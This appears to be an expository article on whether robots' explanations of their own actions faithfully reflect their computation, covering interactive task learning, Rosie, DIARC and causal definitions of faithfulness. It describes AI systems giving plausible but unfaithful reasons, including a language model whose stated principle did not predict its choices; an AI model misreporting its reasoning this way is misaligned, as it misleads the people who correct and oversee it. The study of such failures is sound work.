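# Faithfulness of the explanations that robots give to the people who teach them

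## Robots that learn tasks from a person and answer the person's questions

Some robots learn a job from the person who wants it done. The person describes the task in words, shows parts of it, and answers when the robot asks for something it lacks. Researchers call this interactive task learning, and the term covers software agents as well as machines with arms and wheels. The person who instructs the robot is the teacher, and the method aims at teachers with no training in robotics. Since the two share a language, the teacher can also put questions to the robot: what it sees, why it stopped, how it will go on. A self-explanation is a robot's own answer to a question about why or how it acted, decided or believed something. (Education research uses the same word for the explanations that learners give themselves while they study.)

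A robot's explanation of an action can sound sensible but have little to do with the computation that produced the action. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation reflects that computation. How faithful a robot's explanations can be depends heavily on what the robot has learned and how it represents that knowledge.

### What the teacher says and shows

In *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*, Chai, Cakmak and Sidner imagine an elderly couple who buy a household robot named Mia. Mia can already recognize and grasp common objects, but it has no information about the couple's kitchen. One of them, Katie Smith, points to a cabinet and tells Mia that the waffle maker goes there. Later she asks it to grind an onion. Mia has no stored meaning for "grind" and asks for instructions, so Katie tells it to halve the onion, drop the pieces in the blender and press the button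 on top. From those steps and what happens to the onion, Mia learns a meaning for the verb that it can also apply to a carrot. The couple can then ask Mia "what," "why" and "how" questions to find out what it can and cannot do.

*Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, by Wray, Taatgen and colleagues, defines a task as something that has a goal and several steps, takes minutes or hours, and can be explained or shown by a person. The paper also requires interactive task learning to involve an exchange between two parties, which excludes instructional videos and programs that master Atari games by playing them alone.

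A popular alternative is learning from demonstration alone. The teacher performs the task, or steers the robot's arm through it, and the robot generalizes from the recording. But a person demonstrating a recipe has to add the flour and the sugar in some order, and the robot can't tell from one demonstration whether that order matters. Chai and colleagues point out that the words "in any order" replace several further demonstrations. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, raise a harder problem. A robot that only observes correct play has difficulty learning which moves are illegal and which positions count as failure, both of which a teacher could explain in words.

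A robot can also explain an action later by citing a rule that its teacher stated. Tyshka and Louie write in *Interactive Task Learning for Social Robots* that demonstration records what a person did, while interactive task learning also tries to find out why, and stores rules and concepts instead of "input-output black boxes". In their pilot study, 14 people taught a talking robot to work as a hotel concierge, once by each method. The interactive method seemed to show people more clearly what the robot had learned, and it let them fix speech-recognition errors, but on the whole they found demonstration easier and preferred it.

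### Rosie

Rosie (short for Robotic Soar Instructable Entity) comes from the University of Michigan. It has controlled several robots, including a tabletop arm with a depth camera and a wheeled robot. It has learned more than forty simple games and puzzles, including Tic-Tac-Toe and the Tower of Hanoi, as well as simple cooking steps and delivery errands. Rosie is built on Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a general program that provides memories, a way of choosing actions and a way of learning. Designers and teachers add most of the knowledge.

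*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, a 2012 paper by Mohan, Mininger and colleagues (2025), describes the parts of Soar. Working memory holds the current scene and goals. Procedural memory holds if-then rules that propose actions, compare them and carry out the selected one. Semantic memory holds facts, including word meanings, and episodic memory keeps snapshots of past situations in order. When its knowledge doesn't determine what to do, Soar registers an impasse, and Rosie can respond by asking the teacher a question. Soar can also compile a new rule from the reasoning that resolves an impasse and use it immediately.

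Rosie starts with a few primitive actions (such as picking up and putting down a block), the object properties of colour, size and shape, and some elementary relations of alignment. It learns words from its teacher. To learn "red", it must link the word to an internal symbol (R43 in the paper's example) and that symbol to a region in the space of measured colours. A classifier learns this region from objects that the teacher points out. The word is not tied to colour in advance, so a teacher could make "red" stand for a shape instead. When Rosie uses a word in an answer, the word therefore has the meaning that this teacher's examples gave it.

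Rosie takes longer to learn verbs. In one dialogue, the teacher uses the verb "store", which Rosie has not learned, so Rosie asks for the goal of the action. The teacher's answer contains "in", another word Rosie has not learned. Rosie puts the question about the goal on hold, gets an example of "in" from the teacher (the orange object is in the garbage), and then returns to "store". Rosie tracks unanswered questions with a stack of open topics.

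For a whole task, Rosie stores the goal, the legal actions and their conditions, the states that count as failure, and any advice on playing well. A sentence of the form "if such and such, then you win" gives it a goal. Some tasks are taught only as a procedure, like a cake recipe, and the robot may then have no goal. Laird and colleagues warn that such a robot does not know why it performs each step, and they worry that it will cope badly with interruptions and small changes. Not knowing the reasons also limits what the robot can explain. If the teacher asks why it is folding in the egg whites, a robot that has only the recipe can truthfully answer only that this step follows the last one.

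Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues, in *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models*, sort what a teacher may need to ask Rosie about under three headings:

- Perception is the robot's internal model of the scene: which objects are there, what colour they have, what stands on what.
- Long-term knowledge is what Rosie keeps from one occasion to the next, such as definitions, goals, actions and failure conditions.
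- Instantiated task knowledge is long-term knowledge applied to the present scene. It settles whether Rosie has reached its goal here and now, and which actions are open to it.

### A disagreement over the word "captured"

One exchange from the same work shows how these differ. The teacher tells Rosie, "Three locations in a line are captured." Rosie replies, "I do not see that. Three locations in a line are not captured."

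The reply is baffling on its own, because the teacher can see the three locations. Rosie gave it because of a definition it had learned earlier, under which an object is captured if it is below a red block. Ramaraj and colleagues call such a condition a hidden feature, meaning that it is part of the learned definition but nobody could guess it from the term.

Suppose three locations lie in a row with a block on each, and the outer two blocks are red and the middle one is blue. A teacher who takes "captured" to mean "occupied" counts three captured locations. Rosie correctly perceives the blocks' colours and positions, then applies the rule about red blocks from its long-term knowledge. The outer locations satisfy the rule but the middle one does not, so Rosie rejects the sentence that says there are three in a line. Rosie has applied its own rules correctly, and the teacher is also right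 by the ordinary sense of "captured".

The teacher could now ask "What do you see?", and Rosie would list the blocks it perceives and their colours. The teacher could also ask "What is 'captured'?" to get the definition. Rosie can answer both kinds of question from its stored structures. By comparing the two answers, the teacher can work out the problem alone.

To answer "Why do you say they are not captured?", Rosie must give the rule it applied and the facts it applied the rule to. "Why is the middle one not captured?" is narrower. The teacher expected that spot to be captured and wants to know which condition was missing, in this case a red block on the spot. To answer "How would you capture it?", Rosie must give a plan, which is to lift off the blue block and set down a red one. A robot could answer a what-question correctly by reciting a definition and still answer the why-question wrongly,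 for instance by citing a rule that it holds but did not use on this occasion.

Most work in explainable robotics focuses on why-questions, but people want to ask other kinds of questions too. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) showed 100 people videos and descriptions of household robots at work, collected 1,893 questions from them, and sorted the questions into 12 categories. The questions ranged from simple details of execution to what the robot would do in a hypothetical situation. Self-described novices in robotics asked different questions from people with more experience.

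### What a false reason does to the next lesson

A bad explanation leaves any listener with a wrong belief, but a teacher also acts on that belief, and the action changes the robot. Ramaraj (2021), in *Robots that Help Humans Build Better Mental Models of Robots*, stresses that when something fails, the robot's response directly influences what the instructor says next. In her example, a teacher correctly describes a blue block on a green one to a robot that has learned only the terms "small block" and "medium block". The robot answers "I don't see it." The teacher could just as well take this to mean that the camera is faulty as that the robot lacks a word, and the two problems need different remedies. To choose the right one, the teacher needs an accurate mental model of what the robot perceives, knows and will do.

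*Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning* (Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan, 2021) recommends that a robot that can't do what its teacher asks, and can't say why, should help the teacher identify the missing concept. In the study, ten people taught a simulated robot to build walls of blocks. They knew that a researcher was playing the robot, and the researcher followed a fixed protocol of replies. When one participant asked the robot to move a cylinder to the left of a cube, it replied, "I don't know left of." The participant then pointed to two objects and told the robot that one was left of the other. When another participant asked for a wall, the robot replied, "I cannot do that." The participant asked, "Why can't you do that?", but the protocol had no answer to this, so the researcher repeated the same sentence.

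Neither participant was given a false reason, but the "captured" case can illustrate what one would do. If Rosie had answered the why-question by saying that the three locations do not form a line, the answer would have been plausible but false. The teacher would have taught "line" again, perhaps with a slightly crooked row as the new example. According to Laird and colleagues, Rosie assumes that every instruction is correct and generalizes aggressively from a few examples. The mismatch over colour would have remained, and a sound concept would have gained a bad example. Rosie also carries concepts from one task to the next ("three in a row" serves for Tic-Tac-Toe, Three Men's Morris and Connect-3), so the harm could extend to other games.

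Rosie tries out a lesson immediately, which gives the teacher some protection. The teacher would see Rosie refuse again and might suspect the explanation. But a teacher who can't see the stored rules could just as easily conclude that the robot needs more practice with lines.

### Stored rules and trained networks

In the examples so far, the robot has stored its knowledge in pieces that a person could read. Many robots instead have a policy, which Chai and colleagues define as a function from the perceived state to an action, written π(*s*) → *a*, where *s* is the state and *a* the action. A policy can be a short list of rules or a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers (its weights) that training has adjusted. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements.

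Such a model has no entry for "captured" that anyone could look up. If red blocks affect what it does, the effect is spread across the weights. Chen and Zhou (2026) note in *WCM* that this holds even when part of the network handles language well, because a separate action decoder or policy produces the final motion and leaves the link between reasoning and movement implicit. Even if such a robot explains its reasons fluently, that is not evidence that those reasons influenced the movement.

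The two kinds of design partly overlap. Rosie's rules are readable, but it uses a classifier to judge that a block is red, and it has no readable reasons for that judgement. Some designs built around networks also have explicit components on top.

Engineers were building both kinds in 2025 and 2026, and trained networks drive the humanoids that companies want to put in shops and homes. The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) presented its humanoid IRON in November 2026 and plans to start training it as a store assistant early in 2027. A vision-language-action model turns what IRON senses into movement, while a slower planner coordinates the task with a state machine, an explicit scheme of stages and transitions. The Californian company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on household chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, and the robots completed 56% of the trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical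 AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

Researchers still build systems with readable designs. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) keeps a Soar agent at the centre and uses a large language model mainly to translate, because earlier systems understood too narrow a range of language for ordinary users. *SkillComposer* (2026) describes a system that writes robot programs from plain-language requests, tests them, and stores the successful ones for reuse.

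A user teaches Chen and Zhou's robot step by step in words, and the robot first stores the procedure in an explicit memory. Training later puts a cleaned-up version of the lesson into the weights of the robot's reasoning model. On the hardest task, taking a screwdriver to a drawer, the robot did not succeed reliably before teaching. It succeeded 69% of the time after teaching and 82% after the lesson was added to the weights. Both the stored record and the network then contain the lesson, so an explanation that the robot reads from the record may not describe how the network uses the lesson.

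## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Faithfulness is how well a robot's answer matches its computation. It is easy to confuse with other good qualities of an explanation, and a household example helps show the difference.

### A cup on the top shelf

Suppose a robot puts away the dishes in its teacher's kitchen. It has learned to put glass cups on the top shelf when the teacher's granddaughter is visiting, and to put cups on the bottom shelf in every other case. During one of her visits, the robot picks up a clear plastic cup, which its classifier mislabels as glass, so it puts the cup on the top shelf. The teacher asks, "Why did you put the cup on the top shelf?"

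The robot answers, "Because it is glass and your granddaughter is here." The first half is false, since the cup is plastic, but the answer is still faithful because the robot labelled the cup as glass and decided on that basis. The answer also helps the teacher see that the problem is in the robot's vision rather than in the rule. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) makes a related point about mishaps. A robot may drop an object because it fumbled, or because it wrongly registered an instruction to drop it. An observer can tell these apart only with some faithful account of what the robot was attempting.

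Suppose the robot had answered, "Because it is clean." The cup is clean, and clean cups belong on shelves, so the teacher would have no reason to doubt it. But the answer would be unfaithful, because the robot never checked for dirt when it chose the shelf.

"Because your granddaughter is here" is also true, and this time it gives a real part of the computation. But it leaves out the glass label, so the teacher might conclude that every cup goes up high during visits and be surprised by what the robot does with the next ceramic mug. No explanation can list every cause. Arnold and colleagues accept this and require only that an explanation be accurate about the causes it singles out. By that standard, the answer is faithful but incomplete.

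Suppose the robot also has a rule that cups nobody uses go on the top shelf, and this cup has stood untouched for a year. The robot goes through its rules in order and stops at the first that applies, which is the glass rule. If it then answers "Because nobody uses it," it cites a rule that it holds, that fits the cup, and that would have led to the same shelf. But the robot didn't use that rule to choose the shelf, so the answer is unfaithful. The teacher would have great trouble noticing, because everything she can check is correct.

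None of these unfaithful answers has to be a lie. Lying takes an intent to deceive, and a robot may give a false reason because its designers trained it on the things people say about cups. A faithful answer can also serve bad intentions, since a manufacturer could have the robot mention only the causes that make the product look good. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, write that people commonly believe a robot will not lie and that its knowledge is always correct. Even if robots never lied, a teacher could not infer from this that a robot's answer matches its computation.

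### Where the distinction comes from

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a short opinion piece on language-processing software, is the usual reference for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. The distinction is older than the paper, and they trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". They criticized researchers for repeatedly measuring plausibility and reporting it as faithfulness.

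When testing faithfulness, researchers should not ask people to rate how faithful an explanation is, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They should also not score a model's reasons against reasons that people wrote for the same decision. People's reasons show what the model should have considered, but a faithful explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes.

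Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from usefulness. They imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words behind its decisions, but in fact highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlighted items had no bearing on any decision. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's example less than it seems to, because the highlights help a user who only has to accept or reject an output. A teacher who wants to correct the robot has to know what to correct, and random words would mislead her. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a faithful explanation may still be too technical to help anyone make a decision.

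Jacovi and Goldberg themselves soon called the requirement to reflect the "true reasoning process" vague and incomplete. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they redefined a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes causal information about the decision. They also wanted the mechanism to work the way people naturally understand the explanation.

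In one kind of program, a selector picks words from a text and a predictor makes a decision from those words alone. Researchers had called the selected words faithful by design, since nothing else reached the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a program reading the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector reacts to "Iran", which in their example is associated with negative reviews, but it gives the predictor only "disappointed", a more reasonable basis for the same verdict. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict, yet "Iran" isn't in the explanation, so the stated reason supports the decision without having produced it.

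People can disagree even about what counts as "causal information". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight ways of scoring explanations that pick out parts of a model's input. A stated reason can mean that the decision depended on it, or that it was enough to support the decision. Scores based on these two claims can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The paper concludes that the right score depends on what people use the explanation for. A teacher who asks why the cup went up usually wants to know what she would have to change to make it go elsewhere, so a score that tests dependence suits her better.

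### The causal reading

Dependence can be written down simply. Let *s* be the situation as the robot represents it, π its policy, and *a* = π(*s*) the action it chose. Let *s* − *r* be the same situation with the factor *r* absent and everything else unchanged. An answer that states the set of reasons *R* is faithful, on the causal reading, if

1. π(*s* − *r*) ≠ *a* for every reason *r* in *R*, and
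2. π(*s* − *u*) = *a* for every factor *u* outside *R*.

A faithful explanation meets two conditions. First, the decision would have changed if any stated reason had been absent. Second, the absence of any one unmentioned factor would not have changed the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) combines these conditions by defining a faithful self-explanation as one that mentions a factor if and only if the factor influences the decision.

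For the robot with only the glass rule, "Because it is glass and your granddaughter is here" meets both conditions, since the cup would have gone on the bottom shelf without the glass label or without the visit. "Because it is clean" fails both, since a dirty cup would have gone to the same place and the answer omits two factors that mattered. "Because your granddaughter is here" meets the first condition but fails the second, since it omits the glass label.

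The causal reading is therefore stricter about omissions than Arnold and colleagues are. Taken literally, it is too strict. The cup would also have stayed put if the robot's battery had been flat, so the robot would have to mention that its battery was charged, which teachers don't want to know. The second condition needs a limit on which factors count, like the one in American credit law. A lender who refuses a loan must give the "principal reasons", and according to the official guidance that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, these must describe "factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. These rules amount to both conditions, with the second limited to important causes.

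To test the conditions on a real robot, the tester has to change the robot's label for the cup, say by handing over an opaque mug. The situation *s* contains that label, whatever the cup really is, so swapping the plastic cup for a real glass one would change nothing, because the label would stay the same. "Absent" is also ambiguous, because a cup that isn't glass must be made of something else, and the robot may treat steel differently from china. Where a language model is involved, one changed run proves little. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that identical inputs can produce different outputs on different runs, and that deleting things from an input can make it so unnatural that the model reacts to the oddity.

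### Reasons that only agree with the action

A weaker reading of faithfulness requires only that the stated reasons fit the action. A robot meets this standard if it puts an object on a high shelf and explains that the object is glass and a child is visiting. This reading is far easier to test, because an observer can check the fit from a recording without changing anything in the kitchen.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, in which a model's stated reasoning agrees with its action, from mechanistic faithfulness, in which the reasoning also causes the action. The paper studies driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. In one example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model writes that the next lane is clear and moves over. Its words agree with the manoeuvre, but for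 them to be mechanistically faithful, the car must also drive straight on once the tree is gone. Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but not sufficient, because a policy can write reasons consistent with its action without using them to compute that action.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example from a language model in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They presented OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a scenario in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the men died both times. The explanation matched the first choice, so nobody could have told from that answer alone that the model would not follow its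 stated principle in the second case.

Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This definition is stricter than agreement because it covers cases other than the one explained, but it does not require the explanation to describe the steps inside the model.

A faithful explanation must agree with the scene only if the robot perceives the scene correctly. If the robot mistakes a plastic cup for glass, the explanation "because it is glass" disagrees with the scene but correctly reports how the robot decided. A check that compares the stated reasons with the scene would penalize the robot for reporting its own mistake. Requiring the reasons to agree with the robot's action is safer.

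Some definitions combine these readings. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, call a language model's reasoning faithful if it meets two requirements. First, the reasoning and the answer must take the same position, or the model must openly justify the change. Second, inserting contrary reasoning must affect what the model writes next. The definition does not depend on whether the answer is right. Once they controlled for model and task, the link between accuracy and faithfulness among the 12 models they tested was weak and not statistically significant. A robot that usually chooses the right shelf may therefore still explain its choices unfaithfully.

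### Goals, rules, activations and motors

Several descriptions of the move to the top shelf are correct. The robot applied a rule about glass and visits. Inside its classifier, a pattern of activations (the numbers a network computes from its input) led to the label "glass". A motor in its shoulder turned through a certain angle. If the robot has goals, it may also have been keeping glass away from a child.

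The wording of a question usually indicates which kind of explanation it calls for. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies a scheme by the vision scientist David Marr to machine learning. Questions about what a system does and why concern its overall behaviour and the features of the world that this behaviour tracks. How-questions concern the steps between input and output, and where-questions concern the hardware. On this scheme, one answers a why-question by examining the environment and a how-question by examining the system's internals. This division does not quite fit a robot's explanation of its own behaviour, because the faithfulness of a why-answer also depends on the robot's internals. If a robot in a kitchen explains a choice by saying "Because it is glass", it cites a property of an object, but the explanation is faithful only if a glass label inside the robot influenced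 the choice.

A why-question also implies a contrast, which is often unstated. "Why did you put the cup on the top shelf?" may mean "Why the top shelf and not the bottom one?" or "Why the cup and not the plate?" Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. Thirst explains why he drank water instead of drinking nothing, but not why he preferred water to tea. The conditions have to match the contrast. If the teacher is comparing shelves, the tester looks for changes that would make the robot put the cup on the bottom shelf, and a change that makes it drop the cup is irrelevant.

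"Why" is also ambiguous because it can mean "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Sakai and Nagai take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In their example, a user asks for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. It could answer the first question with "Your younger brother drank it this morning", or the second by saying that the user will then have a cold drink when going out later.

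A robot that has learned rules without goals risks being unfaithful when it explains what an action is for. Suppose it tells its teacher that it put a glass cup on a high shelf "so that your granddaughter can't break it." That was presumably the teacher's purpose in stating the rule about where glass goes. If the robot stored only the rule, the purpose is hers alone and the answer is unfaithful, even if it pleases her. She could test this by putting a stool under the shelf. A robot that aims to keep glass out of reach would look for another place, while a robot with only the rule would still put the cup there.

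A how-question specifies a process to explain instead of a contrast. To answer "How did you decide?", the robot should give the steps in order, first the glass label and then the rule. To answer "How did you get it up there?", it should describe the grip and the lift.

An answer can be faithful at one of these levels without describing the others. "Because it is glass" leaves out the activations and the motor angles, but the teacher didn't ask about those. The credit rules allow the same kind of omission, since a lender must name the factors but need not describe how they counted against the applicant. Still, the higher-level answer is faithful only if some part of the robot's machinery detected that the object was glass and this affected what the robot did.

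*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines that commitment precisely. One of its examples is a small network that takes two pairs of shapes as input and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. A simple algorithm for this checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues set the network's weights by hand so that four of its inner units encode the first result and another four encode the second.

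Given two triangles, then a triangle and a square, the network outputs "false". Overwriting its first four units with the values they take when the first pair is a square and a triangle changes the output to "true". In the algorithm, this corresponds to changing the first verdict from "match" to "no match". Neither pair then matches, so the algorithm also outputs "true". If every such swap has the same effect on both, the algorithm is an exact simplification of the network. If only some do, the share that do measures how well the algorithm approximates the network, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains.

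For a network-driven robot, "because it is glass" would be faithful in this sense if some group of activations had the same causal role as the glass label, so that overwriting the group with its values for a china mug would send the plastic cup to the bottom shelf. If no group of activations behaves like that, the answer is unfaithful, even as a high-level description. A simple rule that always chooses the same shelf as the network is not enough to make the answer faithful because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, we can't infer anything about the causal structure between inputs and outputs from matching outputs alone.

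### Two reasons, either of them enough

The conditions as written give the wrong result for the robot with two rules. The robot put the cup on the top shelf because of the glass rule, so the faithful answer is "because it is glass and your granddaughter is here." But this answer fails the first condition, because without the glass label the robot would still have put the cup on that shelf under its rule about unused cups.

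Philosophers know the first condition as the but-for test, which requires that the effect would not have happened without the cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes two patterns in which this test fails. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes operate together, such as two fatal shots fired at the same moment. In preemption, one cause operates and prevents another from operating. In the paper's example, a loan system rejects Alice because she is a woman, so it never runs the credit check, which she would have failed. Changing only her sex or only her credit record would not get her the loan. Blaming her credit would be convenient for the lender but unfaithful, because the system never checked it.

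One remedy is to hold the inner steps fixed as they actually happened. If we hold fixed that Alice failed no credit check and change her sex, she gets the loan. In the kitchen, if we hold fixed that the rule about unused cups did not fire and remove the glass label, the cup goes on the bottom shelf. The glass label therefore passes the amended test, but disuse fails it, because how often anyone drinks from the cup makes no difference while the glass rule fires. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) uses a similar remedy, removing the preempted events from the scenario before applying the test.

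Another robot might apply both rules at once and use the top shelf if either calls for it. When both do, both are causes of the choice under the accounts of causation that *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) works with. A tester can confirm that each rule is a cause by disabling the other first. An answer that gives only one of the two reasons is partial.

In every possible kitchen, these two robots would put any given cup on the same shelf. The teacher therefore can't tell which robot she has, or which answer is faithful, by changing only the cup or the room. She would need someone to read a reliable trace of the decision or intervene in the robot's internal steps. The pair is also a counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying many tests of faithfulness, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same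 way.

A robot could also claim that its reason was sufficient. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that some decisions have no necessary reason, while sufficient reasons of certain kinds always exist. But knowing that a reason was sufficient doesn't tell us whether the robot used it, since disuse was sufficient too.

### A decision with no short description

Suppose a trained network chooses the shelf based on thousands of slight influences, such as the glint on the cup's rim, the angle of the lamp and the spacing of the other cups, and no single one decides the choice. Every short answer then fails the first condition. But an empty answer meets both conditions, because it gives no reason that could fail and no single omitted factor is enough to change the choice. For such decisions, a tester has to change whole groups of factors together.

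*Solving the Black Box Problem* describes such distributed responsibility as very likely in neural networks. Han and colleagues say that a truly faithful explanation would have to interpret details such as every activation value, which people cannot comprehend. A robot that reported all these values would be giving a faithful explanation, but its teacher would learn nothing from it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that an explanation loses information by simplifying, so it will not match the model on some inputs, and no method can be perfectly faithful. They therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks and kinds of input, and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests giving an explanation credit in proportion to the counterfactual predictions it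 gets right.

Suppose the robot answers, "I tend to put clear cups up high when your granddaughter is here," and the teacher's family tests this by changing the cup or who is there 20 times. If the statement correctly predicts the shelf in 17 of those cases, it scores 85%. The score depends on which changes the family tries, since 20 nearly identical cups would make almost any statement look good. How high it should be depends on the stakes. Geiger and colleagues note that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs but not for others, and 17 out of 20 is less acceptable for knives than for cups. If no short statement predicts the shelf much better than guessing, the most faithful short answer is that the robot has no simple reason.

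## Explanations read from the robot's stored reasoning

Some robots decide by applying rules to facts, and they store both in a form that other parts of their software can read. They also store a trace, which is a record of the facts, rules and goals that went into a decision. When a teacher asks for a reason, the robot can look it up in the trace.

Programs have answered questions from their stored reasoning for more than fifty years. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, moved simulated blocks and answered "why" by naming the goal that a step served. If the user kept asking "why", it named the next higher goal each time, until it reached the user's request. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and asked them for symptoms and test results. A doctor who replied "why" saw the rule that MYCIN was trying to apply.

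### From the question to the answer

In the earlier example of the clear plastic cup, the teacher asks the robot, "Why did you put the cup on the top shelf?" The robot parses the question into symbols for an action, an object and a place. It searches its trace for that action and finds the rule that led to it, along with the facts that satisfied the rule: the cup was labeled as glass, and the teacher's granddaughter was visiting. The rule may also have routine conditions, such as free space on the shelf, so the robot has to select which ones to mention. It then fits the selected symbols into a sentence template and answers, "Because it is glass and your granddaughter is here."

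A "what is" question leads to a stored definition instead, and a "why not" question to a rule that blocked the action.

Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, add three settings that the robot adjusts before it answers. Abstraction determines whether it talks about rooms and cups, or about cells within a room and the handle of a cup. Specificity determines how many considerations it mentions. It might explain a detour only by the crowd in the shorter corridor, or also mention its own energy level and the need to move safely. Verbosity determines how much it reports, from only the last action of a plan to every action with its preconditions and effects. The robot picks the settings from cues such as "very briefly". In one example, a simulated baking robot first lists each bowl it poured from, with the bowl's size and colour. After two requests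 to be more concise, it reports only that it preheated the oven, mixed the ingredients, scraped the mixture onto a tray, baked it and put the tray on the table.

### The argument that such answers are faithful by construction

If the design of a robot guaranteed that its answers match its computation, nobody would need to test them. The case for such a guarantee rests on three premises:

1. The robot draws its answer from the same structures that its decision procedure used.
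2. Selecting and wording the answer preserve the content of those structures.
3. Those structures settled the decision.

If all three conditions hold, the answer is faithful. But researchers had also called explanations like the film-review program's faithful by design, and that program reacted to "Iran" but passed on only "disappointed".

Ordinary software maintenance can make a robot's explanations stop matching its decisions. Suppose one piece of code chooses the shelf and another writes a log entry, "top shelf: glass". A programmer later changes the rule from glass objects to fragile ones and forgets to update the log entry. The robot now puts a china figurine on the top shelf and explains that it is glass, although its classifier labelled the figurine correctly. A log is a good source of explanations only if the code that makes the decision also records which rule it applied and to which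 object.

Without such a record, the robot might later search its rules for one that fits and cite the rule about unused cups instead of the glass rule.

### Rosie's descriptions and definitions

Rosie, a robot that learns games and errands using Soar, changes its stored structures very little before it speaks. If the teacher asks "What do you see?", it describes its internal model of the scene. In an example from Ramaraj and colleagues, three blocks stand on three coloured locations, and Rosie takes six sentences to describe them because it reports each pair twice, once as a block on a location and once as a location below a block. It also uses internal names such as "loc_b". Reporting the model this directly makes the answer tedious but leaves little room for distortion.

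Definitions go through more processing. A teacher tells Rosie that a location is matched if its colour is the colour of the block on it. Asked later what "matched" means, Rosie answers that an object, rather than a location, is matched if it has the colour of a block that is on it. If Rosie's stored rule covers all objects, the answer is faithful and shows that Rosie has generalized the lesson. A green block under another green block would then count as matched. If the stored rule still requires a location, the answer omits that condition. The teacher could find out which rule Rosie has stored by stacking two green blocks and asking which objects are matched.

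A teacher can misunderstand some words even when Rosie repeats its symbols exactly. Ramaraj and colleagues name "size" and "diagonal" as terms that a robot may represent in a fairly arbitrary way. When Rosie reports a medium block, it uses the label from its own reasoning, but the teacher may call the same block small and so get the wrong idea from a faithful answer. Asking for a definition helps with a word like "matched", which has a rule behind it, but helps less with a word whose meaning is a region in a classifier's measurements.

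In an online study, Ramaraj and colleagues showed 12 failed exchanges with Rosie to 64 people and measured how often they identified the cause with and without access to Rosie's answers. The researchers had loaded those answers into the web page beforehand. The study therefore shows what people can do with correct answers. It did not test faithfulness, because the researchers assumed that the robot gives correct answers.

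### DIARC's reasons for refusing

DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect Reflection Cognition) is a robot architecture from Tufts University that checks an instruction before acting on it. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes how the robot checks whether the speaker has the authority to give the order, whether it can do the task, whether it is obliged or permitted to do it, and whether doing it would violate a norm. If a check fails, the robot refuses and gives a reason.

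In one dialogue, a person asks for a mug. The robot has stored the fact that the mug belongs to Ravenna, and a rule that in simplified form reads

belongsTo(*X*, *Y*) and not permitted(*Y*, *A*, use(*X*)) → not proper(*A*, use(*X*)).

In words, it is not proper for anyone (*A*) to use a thing (*X*) without its owner's (*Y*'s) permission. The robot can hand over an object only if using it is proper, so the rule blocks the request. To explain the refusal, the robot puts the two conditions to the left of the arrow into words: "because it belongs to Ravenna, and I need Ravenna's permission." The explanation therefore comes directly from the rule that blocked the action. Scheutz and colleagues contrast this with deep neural networks, which lack such access to their own workings, and warn that a rationalization generated afterwards for such a network can be "deceptive" because nothing guarantees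 that it describes what drove the behaviour.

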